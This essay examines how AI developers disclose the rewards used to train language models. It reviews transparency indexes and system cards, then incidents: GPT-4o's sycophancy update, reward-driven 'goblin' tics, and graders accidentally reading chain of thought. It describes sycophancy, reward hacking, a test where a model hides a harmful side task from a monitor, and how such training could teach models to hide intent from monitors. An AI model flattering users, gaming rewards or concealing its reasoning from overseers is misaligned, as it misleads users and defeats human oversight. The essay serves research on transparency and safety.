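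OpenAI lost the capabilities point after quoting a launch post that described o3 as strong in coding, mathematics, science and visual tasks. The scorers rejected this because the post covered what the model does well, while the indicator covers what the company trained it to do well. These can differ because a model may improve at something that no reward targeted, or fail to improve at something that a reward did target. Seven of the 13 companies published the required list.

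Anthropic scored zero for annotators' instructions because the scorers could not tell whether it still used the detailed instructions in its earlier research papers on human feedback. This suggests that a reward disclosure needs dates, like the field in the Reward Report for when a particular reward was in use. Anthropic discloses that it hires crowd workers through data work platforms to select preferred answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. It has published wellbeing standards for these workers, but not their pay. It replied to most of the other questions about data that the information was proprietary.

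The Index's indicator on the purpose of synthetic data is its most useful one for preference data. In the example answer, a company explains that one of its models writes the candidate responses that people then choose between. Like the older templates, the Index doesn't require this detail, but a company could earn the point by giving it.

### What a high score leaves out

IBM earned every point for data, computing power and methods, but readers can learn little about human judgement from its result. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, the company lists public datasets, web crawling, licensed data and synthetic data as its sources, and reports no new human annotation. It presumably earned the points for instructions and data workers by stating that it had commissioned no such work.

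Human preferences could still have entered the training, because when a developer takes preference data from a public dataset, the Index counts it under public datasets. Any published instructions to the people who gave those preferences would then be in the dataset creator's documentation. An auditor would have to trace each preference dataset to its source to find them.

IBM was also the only company of the 13 to release code for training and running its model, although the Index doesn't require such code to match what the company uses internally. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), which covers a later Stanford survey of the whole field, also reports that training code is rarely shared. This is a serious gap for reward training because the exact scoring rule for a coding task is usually in the code, and any short description of it has to leave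 out special cases.

IBM estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, including $2 million for post-training and related experiments. That share is a rough sign of how much post-training mattered, but it is not known which rewards the money paid for.

The Index covers large companies, but many smaller developers publish on Hugging Face. Liang, Rajani and colleagues studied 32,111 model cards from that platform in *What's documented in AI?* (2024). Developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least. A developer can fill in the training section with a dataset's name and a learning rate without mentioning a reward, so this result is weak evidence of reward disclosure.

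### System cards in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes the training of a newer model in two paragraphs. The paragraph on reinforcement learning describes the results of training, explaining that OpenAI's models learn to "refine their thinking process, try different strategies, and recognize their mistakes". A model can only learn to recognise a mistake if something in training marks it as one, such as an answer key, a unit test, a grader or a person. The section doesn't identify what OpenAI used.

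The description in the later GPT-6 Astra card is very similar, so a reader who compares the two cards can't tell whether OpenAI changed its rewards between them. The paragraph on data has hardly changed either, and lists public information, information from partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers "provide or generate". The Index's scorers had already given the same list in the o3 card a zero because it left the methods unclear. "Generate" could cover both trainers who write example answers and trainers who pick the better of two answers, but only the second group produces preference data.

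The more specific facts about training are among the test results, where OpenAI reports that it trained its agents to undo their own changes at the end of long tasks while protecting simulated user work. The training environment therefore contained edits that the agent should leave alone. Readers still don't know how the scoring distinguished the user's edits from the agent's, or how much reward an agent lost by deleting the wrong file.

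Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, such as an email. OpenAI warns that it took its two tests for this attack from the same data as the training. Good results on these tests therefore do not show that the model can resist new attacks. Readers need to know how a test relates to training to interpret its score, and a reward disclosure could record this for every test.

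OpenAI also examines the graders in its tests more closely than those in its training. In one test of how well a monitoring model can detect misbehaviour from the chain of thought, the tested model receives a hint through its memory. The monitor flagged many cases in which the reasoning appeared to use the hint, but a separate grader detected no effect on the final answer, so the test counted the monitor as wrong. After reading samples by hand, OpenAI concluded that this disagreement might explain much of the poor result. It withdrew this test and a similar one from future cards until it could fix them.

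A training grader could make the same kind of error. That would be worse than an error in a test, because it would change the model rather than produce a misleading number that the company can correct later. The card's training section has no comparable account of how OpenAI checked its training graders.

On HealthBench, GPT-5.4's answers averaged 3,311 characters, 24% more than GPT-5.2's, while its score fell from 63.3% to 62.6%. It also asked users for missing context much less often. A reward might have favoured thorough answers, a penalty might have discouraged questions, or the changes might be side effects of training on other tasks. OpenAI could compare its reward records for the two models to judge which explanation is likely, but outsiders can't.

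Anthropic's disclosure varies considerably from card to card. Its *System Card* (2025), for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, reports tests for reward hacking, which are evidence about the result of training. Its 2026 cards range from the Mythos 5 card, whose training section has one sentence on post-training, to the Mythos 5.1 card, which describes the login flaw in detail. Without a common template, Anthropic can decide at each release how much to explain.

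Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro card falls in between, listing types of feedback but no rewards or weights. Each card covers a different part of the question, and a reader can't combine the parts because they describe different models.

### Open recipes

Some developers publish the reward itself, as DeepSeek did for its reasoning model R1. The company's 2025 paper on R1 describes the reward more exactly than any of the system cards above, although R1 did poorly in the Index. In Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek earned only two of the 12 points for data acquisition, with none for explaining how it acquired its data.

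DeepSeek began with an experimental model, R1-Zero, which it trained with two automatic rewards. The accuracy reward was for verifiably correct answers to mathematics and coding tasks. The format reward was for responses that put their reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek did not use a trained reward model for this stage because it expected reward hacking in a large training run.

R1-Zero often mixed languages in its reasoning, so for R1, DeepSeek added a language consistency reward, equal to the proportion of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. On reasoning tasks, it added this reward to the accuracy reward. DeepSeek reported that the language reward slightly reduced performance but made the reasoning easier to read. In a later stage, it also used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness on general prompts. The helpfulness score depended only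 on the final summary, while the harmlessness score covered the whole response, including the reasoning.

A reader can use this description to work out what the rewards favour. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. A correct answer with only 40% of its reasoning words in the target language then earns 1.4 in total, while a wrong answer with reasoning entirely in that language earns 1. Since the language reward lies between 0 and 1, a correct answer can never score below a wrong one, however badly it mixes languages. A reader could not work this out from a card that only mentions rewarding accuracy and readability.

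DeepSeek released R1's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) but not the training prompts, the tests or the reward models. Outsiders can analyse the reward formula but can't check the tests for weaknesses. When a company releases a preference dataset without explaining how it was used, outsiders can inspect the data but don't know what role it played in training.

In 2024, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, published both the reward rule and the tasks for the final stage of training Tülu 3. The model received a reward of 10 for a response that passed an automatic check and 0 for one that failed. The tasks were school mathematics, competition mathematics and instructions with checkable requirements. Ai2 released the prompts, the code and the preference data from an earlier stage, so a researcher could run the checks and look for bad responses that pass them.

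Readers need both the figure of 10 and β to tell how strongly the developer pushed the model, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the training objective as dividing β by ten. For example, a reward of 10 with β at 0.1 favours the same behaviour as a reward of 1 with β at 0.01.

Ai2 also released reinforcement learning data with Olmo 3, and NVIDIA released training environments with its Nemotron 3 models. These examples weaken the claim that detailed reward disclosure is impractical. They are weaker evidence about what the largest companies could publish, since Ai2 has no commercial product to protect and NVIDIA makes most of its money from chips. The Index excludes non-profit developers, including Ai2, so one of the fullest disclosures is missing from the main survey.

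### What behaviour specifications leave open

Companies are far more open about how they want their models to behave. Four of the Index's indicators cover this: which behaviours a company permits or prohibits, what style of response it wants, what default instructions it gives the model, and whether users can see the model's intermediate reasoning. The table compares the results with those for data acquisition, which covers annotators, their instructions, usage data and synthetic data.

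| Company | Behaviour policy | Data acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| Anthropic | 100% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 75% | 8% |
| Google | 75% | 33% |
| Meta | 75% | 33% |
| DeepSeek | 75% | 17% |
| xAI | 75% | 0% |
| Mistral | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 companies | 67% | 31% |

The difference is largest at Anthropic and xAI, with OpenAI close behind. Companies have good reasons to publish behaviour policies, since customers need to know what a product will refuse to do and a policy reveals little that would help a competitor train a model. But disclosing data sources could expose a company to copyright lawsuits, as Wan and colleagues point out.

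Companies also disclose less about the effects of their safety training than about their plans for it. Eight companies listed the safety measures they apply in post-training. Five of them connected those measures to particular risks, and only three (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published tests of how well the measures worked.

Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, which OpenAI reorganised in October 2026, are the best-known behaviour specifications. A specification can establish that one answer is better than another, but to train a model, a developer must also decide how much better it is and what to do when two principles conflict in the same answer. These decisions become part of the reward, and two developers following the same specification could make them differently.

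A model that operates a computer should check with the user before a high-risk action, such as a large payment. OpenAI used to train a single confirmation policy into the model. It trained GPT-5.4 instead to follow whatever confirmation policy appears in its instructions, within OpenAI's own rules for high-risk actions. OpenAI can now change the policy quickly, and developers can adapt it to their products.

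A reader who has the whole policy still doesn't know how training scored the two possible mistakes, acting without permission and asking when there was no need. Suppose the first mistake costs a points and the second costs b, and the model puts the probability that an action is high-risk at p. Acting without asking then has an expected cost of p · a, and asking has an expected cost of (1 − p) · b. Asking is the better choice when:

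p > b / (a + b)

If a model loses 1 point for acting without needed permission and 1 point for asking an unnecessary question, it does best to ask when the probability that permission is needed is above 50%. If another model loses 9 points for acting without permission and still 1 for an unnecessary question, it does best to ask when that probability is above 10%. Both models would have trained on the same written policy, but the second would interrupt its users far more often.

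OpenAI evidently cares about both mistakes, because its tests for GPT-5.4 also measure unnecessary requests for confirmation. It could publish the ratio of a to b in a single line, and developers would learn more from that ratio about when the model will interrupt than from another page of policy.

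## Incidents traced to reward signals

Developers do not always catch a badly designed reward before release, which makes the gaps in public documentation matter more. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of several such cases. The questions for each case are what was public when the model came out, which recorded fact would have pointed to the cause, and whether anyone could have acted on it.

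Accounts of these incidents exist only where a company looked for a cause and chose to publish what it found, so they can't show how common such faults are. They probably overrepresent faults that are easy to notice. The companies also investigated themselves, mostly with data that outsiders have not seen.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users even when this did them no good. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) lists effects beyond flattery, such as validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

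By Sunday staff knew something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter explanation OpenAI had published a few days before the detailed one.

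The detailed account contains more about rewards than the training sections of OpenAI's system cards do. The company develops many small changes to training, tests them separately and combines them into one updated model. During reinforcement learning, it uses several reward signals to score whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the Model Spec and liked by users. OpenAI writes that the set of signals "and their relative weighting" shape the trained model's behaviour.

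The April update included changes to memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user), the freshness of the data and the use of feedback. The feedback change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, but does not identify that signal. Adding a reward can weaken an existing one even if the existing one is unchanged, because each signal's influence depends on its weight relative to the others.

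OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it did not report retraining the model without the votes to see whether the flattery disappeared. The votes therefore probably contributed, but they have not been shown to be the only cause. Memory may have contributed too, since OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

The two explanations also differ on whether the use of votes was new, and outsiders can't resolve the difference. In the shorter one, OpenAI describes votes as a routine way to teach its models to apply the Model Spec, and blames too much attention to short-term feedback. In the detailed one, OpenAI describes the votes as an additional signal introduced with this update. Both can be true if OpenAI already used votes in some other form, but then the important fact is what changed, which OpenAI doesn't state in either explanation.

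Most of the evidence before the launch looked good. The model did well on fixed sets of test questions covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new model and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. It launched the model because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

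The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared. It counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the new reward had trained the model to do well on those votes. A good result mostly confirmed that the training had worked and could not show whether votes were a good thing to train for. Anyone who saw the list of rewards next to the list of launch tests could have noticed the overlap. In the terms of the Reward Report template, OpenAI was using one measure both as a performance metric and as a check on the result.

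OpenAI made very little of this public at release. It expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it, and has since admitted that its release notes "didn't have enough information about the changes we'd made". A useful changelog entry would have included the date, the new reward from votes, and the weight of the primary signal before and after the update.

Publishing this entry probably wouldn't have helped users much, because the episode lasted less than a week and people complained about the behaviour without knowing its cause. The entry would have been more useful inside OpenAI. The people deciding on the launch had to weigh a few testers' unease against good metrics. If they had read that a reward based on approval had gained influence at the expense of the main reward, they would have had a concrete reason to take the unease seriously and to test for sycophancy before launch.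 But the company already understood the general risk, so a record would have changed the decision only if it showed the specific change to the people deciding.

OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. None of these commitments covers rewards, so OpenAI could keep them all and still add a new reward signal without telling anyone outside the company.

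### Goblins in ChatGPT

A year later, OpenAI traced a much less harmful habit to a reward. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 29 April 2026) explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

The first clear signs came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for "goblin" and "gremlin" to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem alarming at the time, and the company did not find the cause.

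Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, and OpenAI then looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The word was about 78 times as frequent per response with that personality as without it.

The goblins could still have been a reaction to the personality's system prompt, which told the model to be playful with language, or training could have taught the model to use them. To find out which, OpenAI looked at rewards from reinforcement learning, during which a model makes many attempts at the same task. With help from Codex, its coding agent, the company compared the rewards for attempts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the rewards for attempts at the same task that didn't.

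In an invented example, a model explains the tides eight times. The three explanations that mention a goblin get an average reward of 7.1, and the other five average 6.4. The topic can't explain the difference of 0.7, because all eight explanations are about the tides. A developer can make this comparison for each reward signal separately, without a theory of why a reward might favour a word.

The reward signal that stood out was the one OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality. It scored answers that mentioned creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, though that figure doesn't measure how much higher. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the word from that of the surrounding style, since an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too. This hardly matters for explaining the habit, because answers about goblins received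 higher rewards and training therefore made them more likely, whichever feature the reward was responding to.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but goblins also appeared in responses without it. OpenAI tracked these mentions during training and found that they grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt, though they started from a lower level without it. Knowing where the reward was applied was therefore not enough to predict where it would affect the model's behavior.

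The habit could also spread through fine-tuning data. OpenAI uses some of the answers that models produce in training as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes a model more likely to repeat any quirks in those answers. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

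OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. The model never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions. The published figures don't separate the effect of the reused answers from the effect of any training GPT-5.5 did with the original reward.

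At release, users could see the personality in a menu, but the training section of the GPT-5.4 system card named no rewards. Knowing that this personality had a separate reward, and that one model's answers were used to train the next, would have pointed to the cause. With a list of style rewards, the staff who investigated verbal tics in November could have run the paired comparison on each reward months earlier than they did. OpenAI presumably had this information somewhere in its code and configuration files, but not in a convenient list.

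Outsiders could have counted words under each personality and reported the pattern, but only OpenAI had the rewarded answers needed for the comparison. The goblins were unimportant in themselves. The case matters because the effects of a reward that favoured unearned confidence, for example, could spread in the same two ways, and there would be no odd word to search for.

### Reasoning that graders could read

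If a model's reward depends on its chain of thought, the model can learn to write reasoning that scores well instead of reasoning that reveals what it is doing. People who monitor the chain of thought are then less likely to catch misbehaviour. Anthropic and OpenAI have both accidentally exposed chains of thought to their scoring systems.

Anthropic had made public statements about training on the chain of thought before it discovered its largest error. On 5 December 2025, it added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it had tried to avoid directly influencing the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, but reported that a technical error had made the reward depend on it in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes (an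 episode is one attempt at a task). All the affected episodes involved a simulated user who wanted a long report on a topic related to misuse, and they were concentrated towards the end of training.

Two months later, Anthropic reported a much larger exposure in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April. The update covers Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners. In about 8% of that model's reinforcement learning episodes, a technical error gave the reward code access to the chain of thought. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic gave no percentage for those two models, although others have since quoted 8% for all three. Anthropic's description of the error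 does not explain how it was found.

How much harm this could do depends on how the reward code used the model's reasoning. A program that checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total will give the same score regardless of the reasoning, but a reward model that processes the whole record may give a lower score to an attempt in which the model writes that it is about to cheat. Readers argued over this point in replies to a forum copy of a post criticizing the error, and one doubted that the reasoning could have mattered in tasks with checkable results. Anthropic partly settled the question by acknowledging that reward models, which it calls preference models, were given the reasoning in some cases. It does not know whether this significantly changed how the model reasons.

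That post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, is by Redwood Research, an AI safety research group (CoT stands for chain of thought). Redwood counts a third incident, in which Claude Opus 4 was also trained with its reasoning exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not been clear about whether it wanted to avoid this. Redwood credits Anthropic with reporting the errors openly and accepts that the company's safety case did not rely much on readable reasoning, but argues that a careful developer would not make such a mistake repeatedly. It estimates that someone could have noticed the problem in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 within a few hours by reading a sample of what the reward code received, and that a process for catching most such faults would have taken one person a couple of weeks.

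Redwood speculated that many teams at Anthropic were building training environments and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this error. Its estimate of the effort assumes that whoever read the samples knew that exposed reasoning was a fault.

In the same post, Redwood applauded OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward, but OpenAI soon found that some graders had been able to read the chain of thought. It found this by building a system that automatically detects when reasoning could affect the reward and running it over past training runs, and it reported the result in May 2026. Graders with this access scored 1.5% of the episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the affected models, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, which examines OpenAI's account.

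OpenAI concluded from three kinds of evidence that the exposure had probably done little damage. First, it compared graders that could read the reasoning with graders that could not, and the two kinds disagreed about as often as two graders with slightly different prompts. Second, a measure of how well monitors can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. The company also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no change in this measure. Third, it ran experiments in which various amounts of training on the reasoning left several of its properties unchanged.

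Redwood mostly agreed, and judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news had caused. Its remaining doubt is about effects too rare to measure. Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected episodes, the model's reasoning mentions a goal of gaining power, and the grader lowers the reward only in those. This would be about 15 episodes in every million (the review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently by mistake). The grader's average scores and the general measure of monitoring would hardly change, but over a large enough training run, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal. Redwood put the chance that the training had suppressed something of this kind at about 3%.

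The importance of such a weak pressure depends on how much reinforcement learning OpenAI did, which the company treats as commercially sensitive. Redwood calls that amount the most important fact missing from OpenAI's account. As a partial substitute, OpenAI reported that all but one of its experiments had more affected samples than any released model. This reassured Redwood about the properties the experiments measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but less about rare admissions of bad intent, which a model might unlearn at a different speed.

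OpenAI showed Redwood a draft and then added answers to Redwood's most important questions, which improved the published account. Redwood still found that the argument would not convince a reader who assumed OpenAI had selected its evidence to reassure people. This is a problem for auditors because a company can be open about a fault and still withhold the one number needed to judge how serious it is.

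OpenAI disclosed nothing at release, and the Opus 4.6 card was falsely reassuring because its figure of below 0.01% covered only the smaller of two errors. If the larger error affected that model at a rate similar to the one in Mythos Preview, the true exposure was about 800 times the published limit or more. The card's changelog has entries up to 6 March 2026, but none corrects the passage. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed the error on the day it announced the model, but in a separate risk document rather than in the training section of the system card.

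A record of what each scoring system receives as input would have pointed to the problem. A list of rewards wouldn't include this information, and neither would a grader's rubric, which can be about the final answer even when the grader also reads everything before it.

Anthropic could have used this fact to fix the error before training Mythos Preview, and outside researchers could have read a result in the Opus 4.6 card differently. In that test, the model had to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Opus 4.5's reasoning mentioned the side task in 74% of attempts, but the figure fell to 26% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic suggested that training on earlier models' reasoning might explain why its newer models don't reliably mention such tasks. Exposed reasoning was another possible explanation, but readers had no way of knowing that the exposure was more than negligible.

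The exposure may have had little to do with that result. A reader in the forum discussion pointed out, from Anthropic's later system cards, that the error had affected 7.8% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.7 and far fewer for Claude Opus 4.8. The reader added that this reduction made no significant difference to how often the model succeeded in the same kind of test. Redwood also suspects that other parts of training have shaped Claude's reasoning more than these accidents have. One possible route is Anthropic's practice of training new models partly on transcripts from older ones, in a chain that goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A record that covered only one model's training would not show any such influence.

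### Disclosing what nobody knows

One objection to reward disclosure is that a developer can't disclose what it doesn't know. In these cases, OpenAI did not know that it was rewarding mentions of goblins, and neither company knew that its graders could read the chain of thought. Even a disclosure form filled in honestly at release would have been wrong.

In the goblin case, OpenAI knew about the reward but not its effect. It could have accurately recorded that it scored answers for a nerdy style, which prompt triggered the scoring, and where it reused the answers. A form with those entries would have correctly described how the training was implemented but given an incomplete account of the result. Similarly, in the GPT-4o case, the company knew that it had added a reward based on votes but misjudged the consequences.

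The objection is strongest for the chains of thought, where the developers were mistaken about the implementation itself. The usual reply is that whoever fills in a form has to find out any answers they don't already know. OpenAI's experience supports this. When the company built a tool to search for exposed reasoning, it found cases it had missed in completed training runs.

Anthropic's experience counts against the reply. The company had in effect already said in public, twice, whether its graders could read the chain of thought, and the second time it gave a figure for the exceptions. The larger error still went unreported because what the company believed was out of date or incomplete. A form asking the same question would probably have received the same answer.

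It would be better to ask how the developer knows. The entry would then record which grader inputs someone inspected, from which environments, at what stage of training and with what result. A company that had inspected nothing would have to leave the field blank or fabricate an answer, and fabrication is much more serious than repeating an honest mistake. The entry can still be wrong, particularly if the inspection misses a faulty environment, but an auditor would have a specific inspection to repeat.

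A specific answer can be useful even when it is wrong. Because Anthropic had published a figure for Opus 4.6, outsiders could see in April exactly what the new information contradicted. It would not have contradicted a general assurance about careful training. But people rely on a specific wrong answer until it is corrected, so a disclosure would need both a duty to correct earlier entries and a changelog to record the corrections.

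Required checks can also miss problems, however well they are worded. Anthropic already examines its environments before training for opportunities to hack the reward and for mismatches between a task's instructions and its scoring. It has found and fixed many problems this way, but it has not measured how many it misses. A grader that reads the chain of thought falls into neither category. Anthropic also tested a key component of its training-time monitoring on known reward hacks. The component reliably caught about 90% of them but missed one in which a model states a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepts it.

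A form can make developers check for faults that someone has already thought of. Exposed reasoning was such a fault by December 2025, when Anthropic clarified its practice. Nobody would have thought to include a question about goblins, and for unforeseen faults like that, a record of the rewards becomes useful only after someone has noticed odd behaviour. It can then cut the search for a cause from months to days.

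## Experiments on which reward-design choices change behaviour

Incidents are poor evidence of which details of reward training matter, because several things usually change at once, as they did in OpenAI's GPT-4o update. In a controlled experiment, researchers change one detail, keep the rest the same and compare the resulting models. If the models differ, there is good reason to include that detail in a reward disclosure.

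### How far training pushes against a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a developer keeps optimising a language model against an imperfect reward model. Human judgements would have cost too much, so the OpenAI researchers replaced them with a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and treated its scores as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on those labels, then optimised language models from the GPT-3 family against the smaller models' scores.

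The true reward rose at first and later fell, although the smaller reward model's score kept rising. The researchers fitted one formula for reinforcement learning and another for best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In both, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are fitted constants:

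Best-of-n: gain in true reward = d · (a − b · d)

Reinforcement learning: gain in true reward = d · (a − b · log d)

With best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it reaches zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Two developers with the same reward model could therefore get a much better language model or no improvement, depending on when they stopped optimising. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still held at 60,000.

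In these experiments, the amount of comparison data mattered more than the size of the language model. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, while language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues found that the strength of the KL penalty made no measurable difference to the true reward at a given KL divergence. A stronger penalty only made the true reward level off sooner, much as stopping early would, though they warned that this result might depend on their training settings. In the sky example, β determines the outcome because training is assumed to reach its optimum. A real run can stop before then, so the final KL divergence is a better indicator of over-optimisation than β.

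Over-optimisation also occurs when developers train without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods such as direct preference optimization, and uses GPT-4's choices between answers in place of a true reward. The formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these results well. Correcting for the length of answers did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

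Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model the true rewards of possible answers as random draws from a bell curve, and prove that the average gain cannot exceed:

s · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here s is the standard deviation of the true reward across answers, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms in the brackets sets the limit.

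If pM is 1,000 and K is large, the ceiling is 3.9 times s, and a hundred times as much data raises it only to 4.9 times s. If K is 5, the ceiling is 3.2 times s with either amount of data. A reader therefore needs both the amount of data and the KL divergence to judge whether a developer optimised too hard.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For the smallest models, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true reward, but a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the experiment supports slow growth with data more firmly than the exact curve. The growth was still slow when about a third of the labels were wrong. The researchers used these rewards to select or reweight answers that a fixed model had already written, not to train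 a language model.

In the formula, doubling pM from 100,000 to 200,000 raises the ceiling by less than 3%. A company that treats the size of its preference data as a trade secret could therefore publish just the nearest power of ten, and readers would lose little information.

### What the preference data contain

Two datasets of the same size can teach very different preferences. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find these preferences without guessing them in advance. They convert the difference between the answers in each pair into numbers, then use a sparse autoencoder to break those numbers into a few recognisable features, such as the use of emojis. Finally, they estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

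They applied this to seven widely used datasets and found direct conflicts between them. In data from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered the win rate by 14 points. Jokes helped an answer in the Reddit and LMArena data but hurt it in HH-RLHF. A developer who mixes these datasets trains the reward model on conflicting preferences, and listing the datasets doesn't show which preferences the model learned.

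The researchers then ran a controlled experiment on the refusals. They trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on LMArena data and tested how often it preferred safe answers. It did so in 8.9% of cases, compared with 25% for random guessing. They then reversed the labels on up to 1,000 examples in which users had most clearly preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. With 1,000 labels reversed, accuracy on safety rose to 46.2%, and the other abilities in the test did not measurably decline. Two developers could therefore both truthfully name LMArena as their source and still have reward models that score responses to harmful requests very differently. The researchers didn't train a language model on the scores in this experiment, so it doesn't measure how much that training would change a model's behaviour.

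How a developer generates the candidate answers also limits what annotators can teach. Annotators for two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, were given the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers to each prompt with deliberately diverse values, and these differed more in content. The annotators and topics also differed between the datasets, so this is not a controlled comparison. But annotators can't express a preference about something that is the same in every answer, which is a good reason to record where the candidates came from.

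Facts about annotators can also mislead. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model could still learn to penalise mentions of sustainability on every prompt, and nobody would predict this from a table of the annotators' politics.

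An average can also hide disagreement. Annotators in the same dataset strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs overall, but an estimated 18% had the opposite preference.

### The model that a reward model starts from

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the language model that a reward model starts from affects its scores. The study used ten leading models from the reward-model leaderboard introduced in *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). All ten started from Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma.

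The researchers asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a possible answer. Models built on Llama gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma gave higher ranks to words about relationships, such as "friends". Earlier work by several of the same researchers included two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The Llama version gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom", and the Gemma version to variations of "Love".

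To isolate the cause, Christian's team trained new reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same data and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early, levelled off about a third of the way through training and never closed. On a different dataset, about 100,000 comparisons removed most of it. Models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both the Llama and Gemma models after 100,000 comparisons. Another team trained Llama and Gemma reward models with a method that preserves more of the starting model, and these still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons.

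The main weaknesses are that one-word answers are far from normal use and that the researchers did not train language models on these scores. The finding still shows that preference data and a fitting formula don't fully determine a reward model. A disclosure can name the starting model in one line, and details about annotators can't replace that information.

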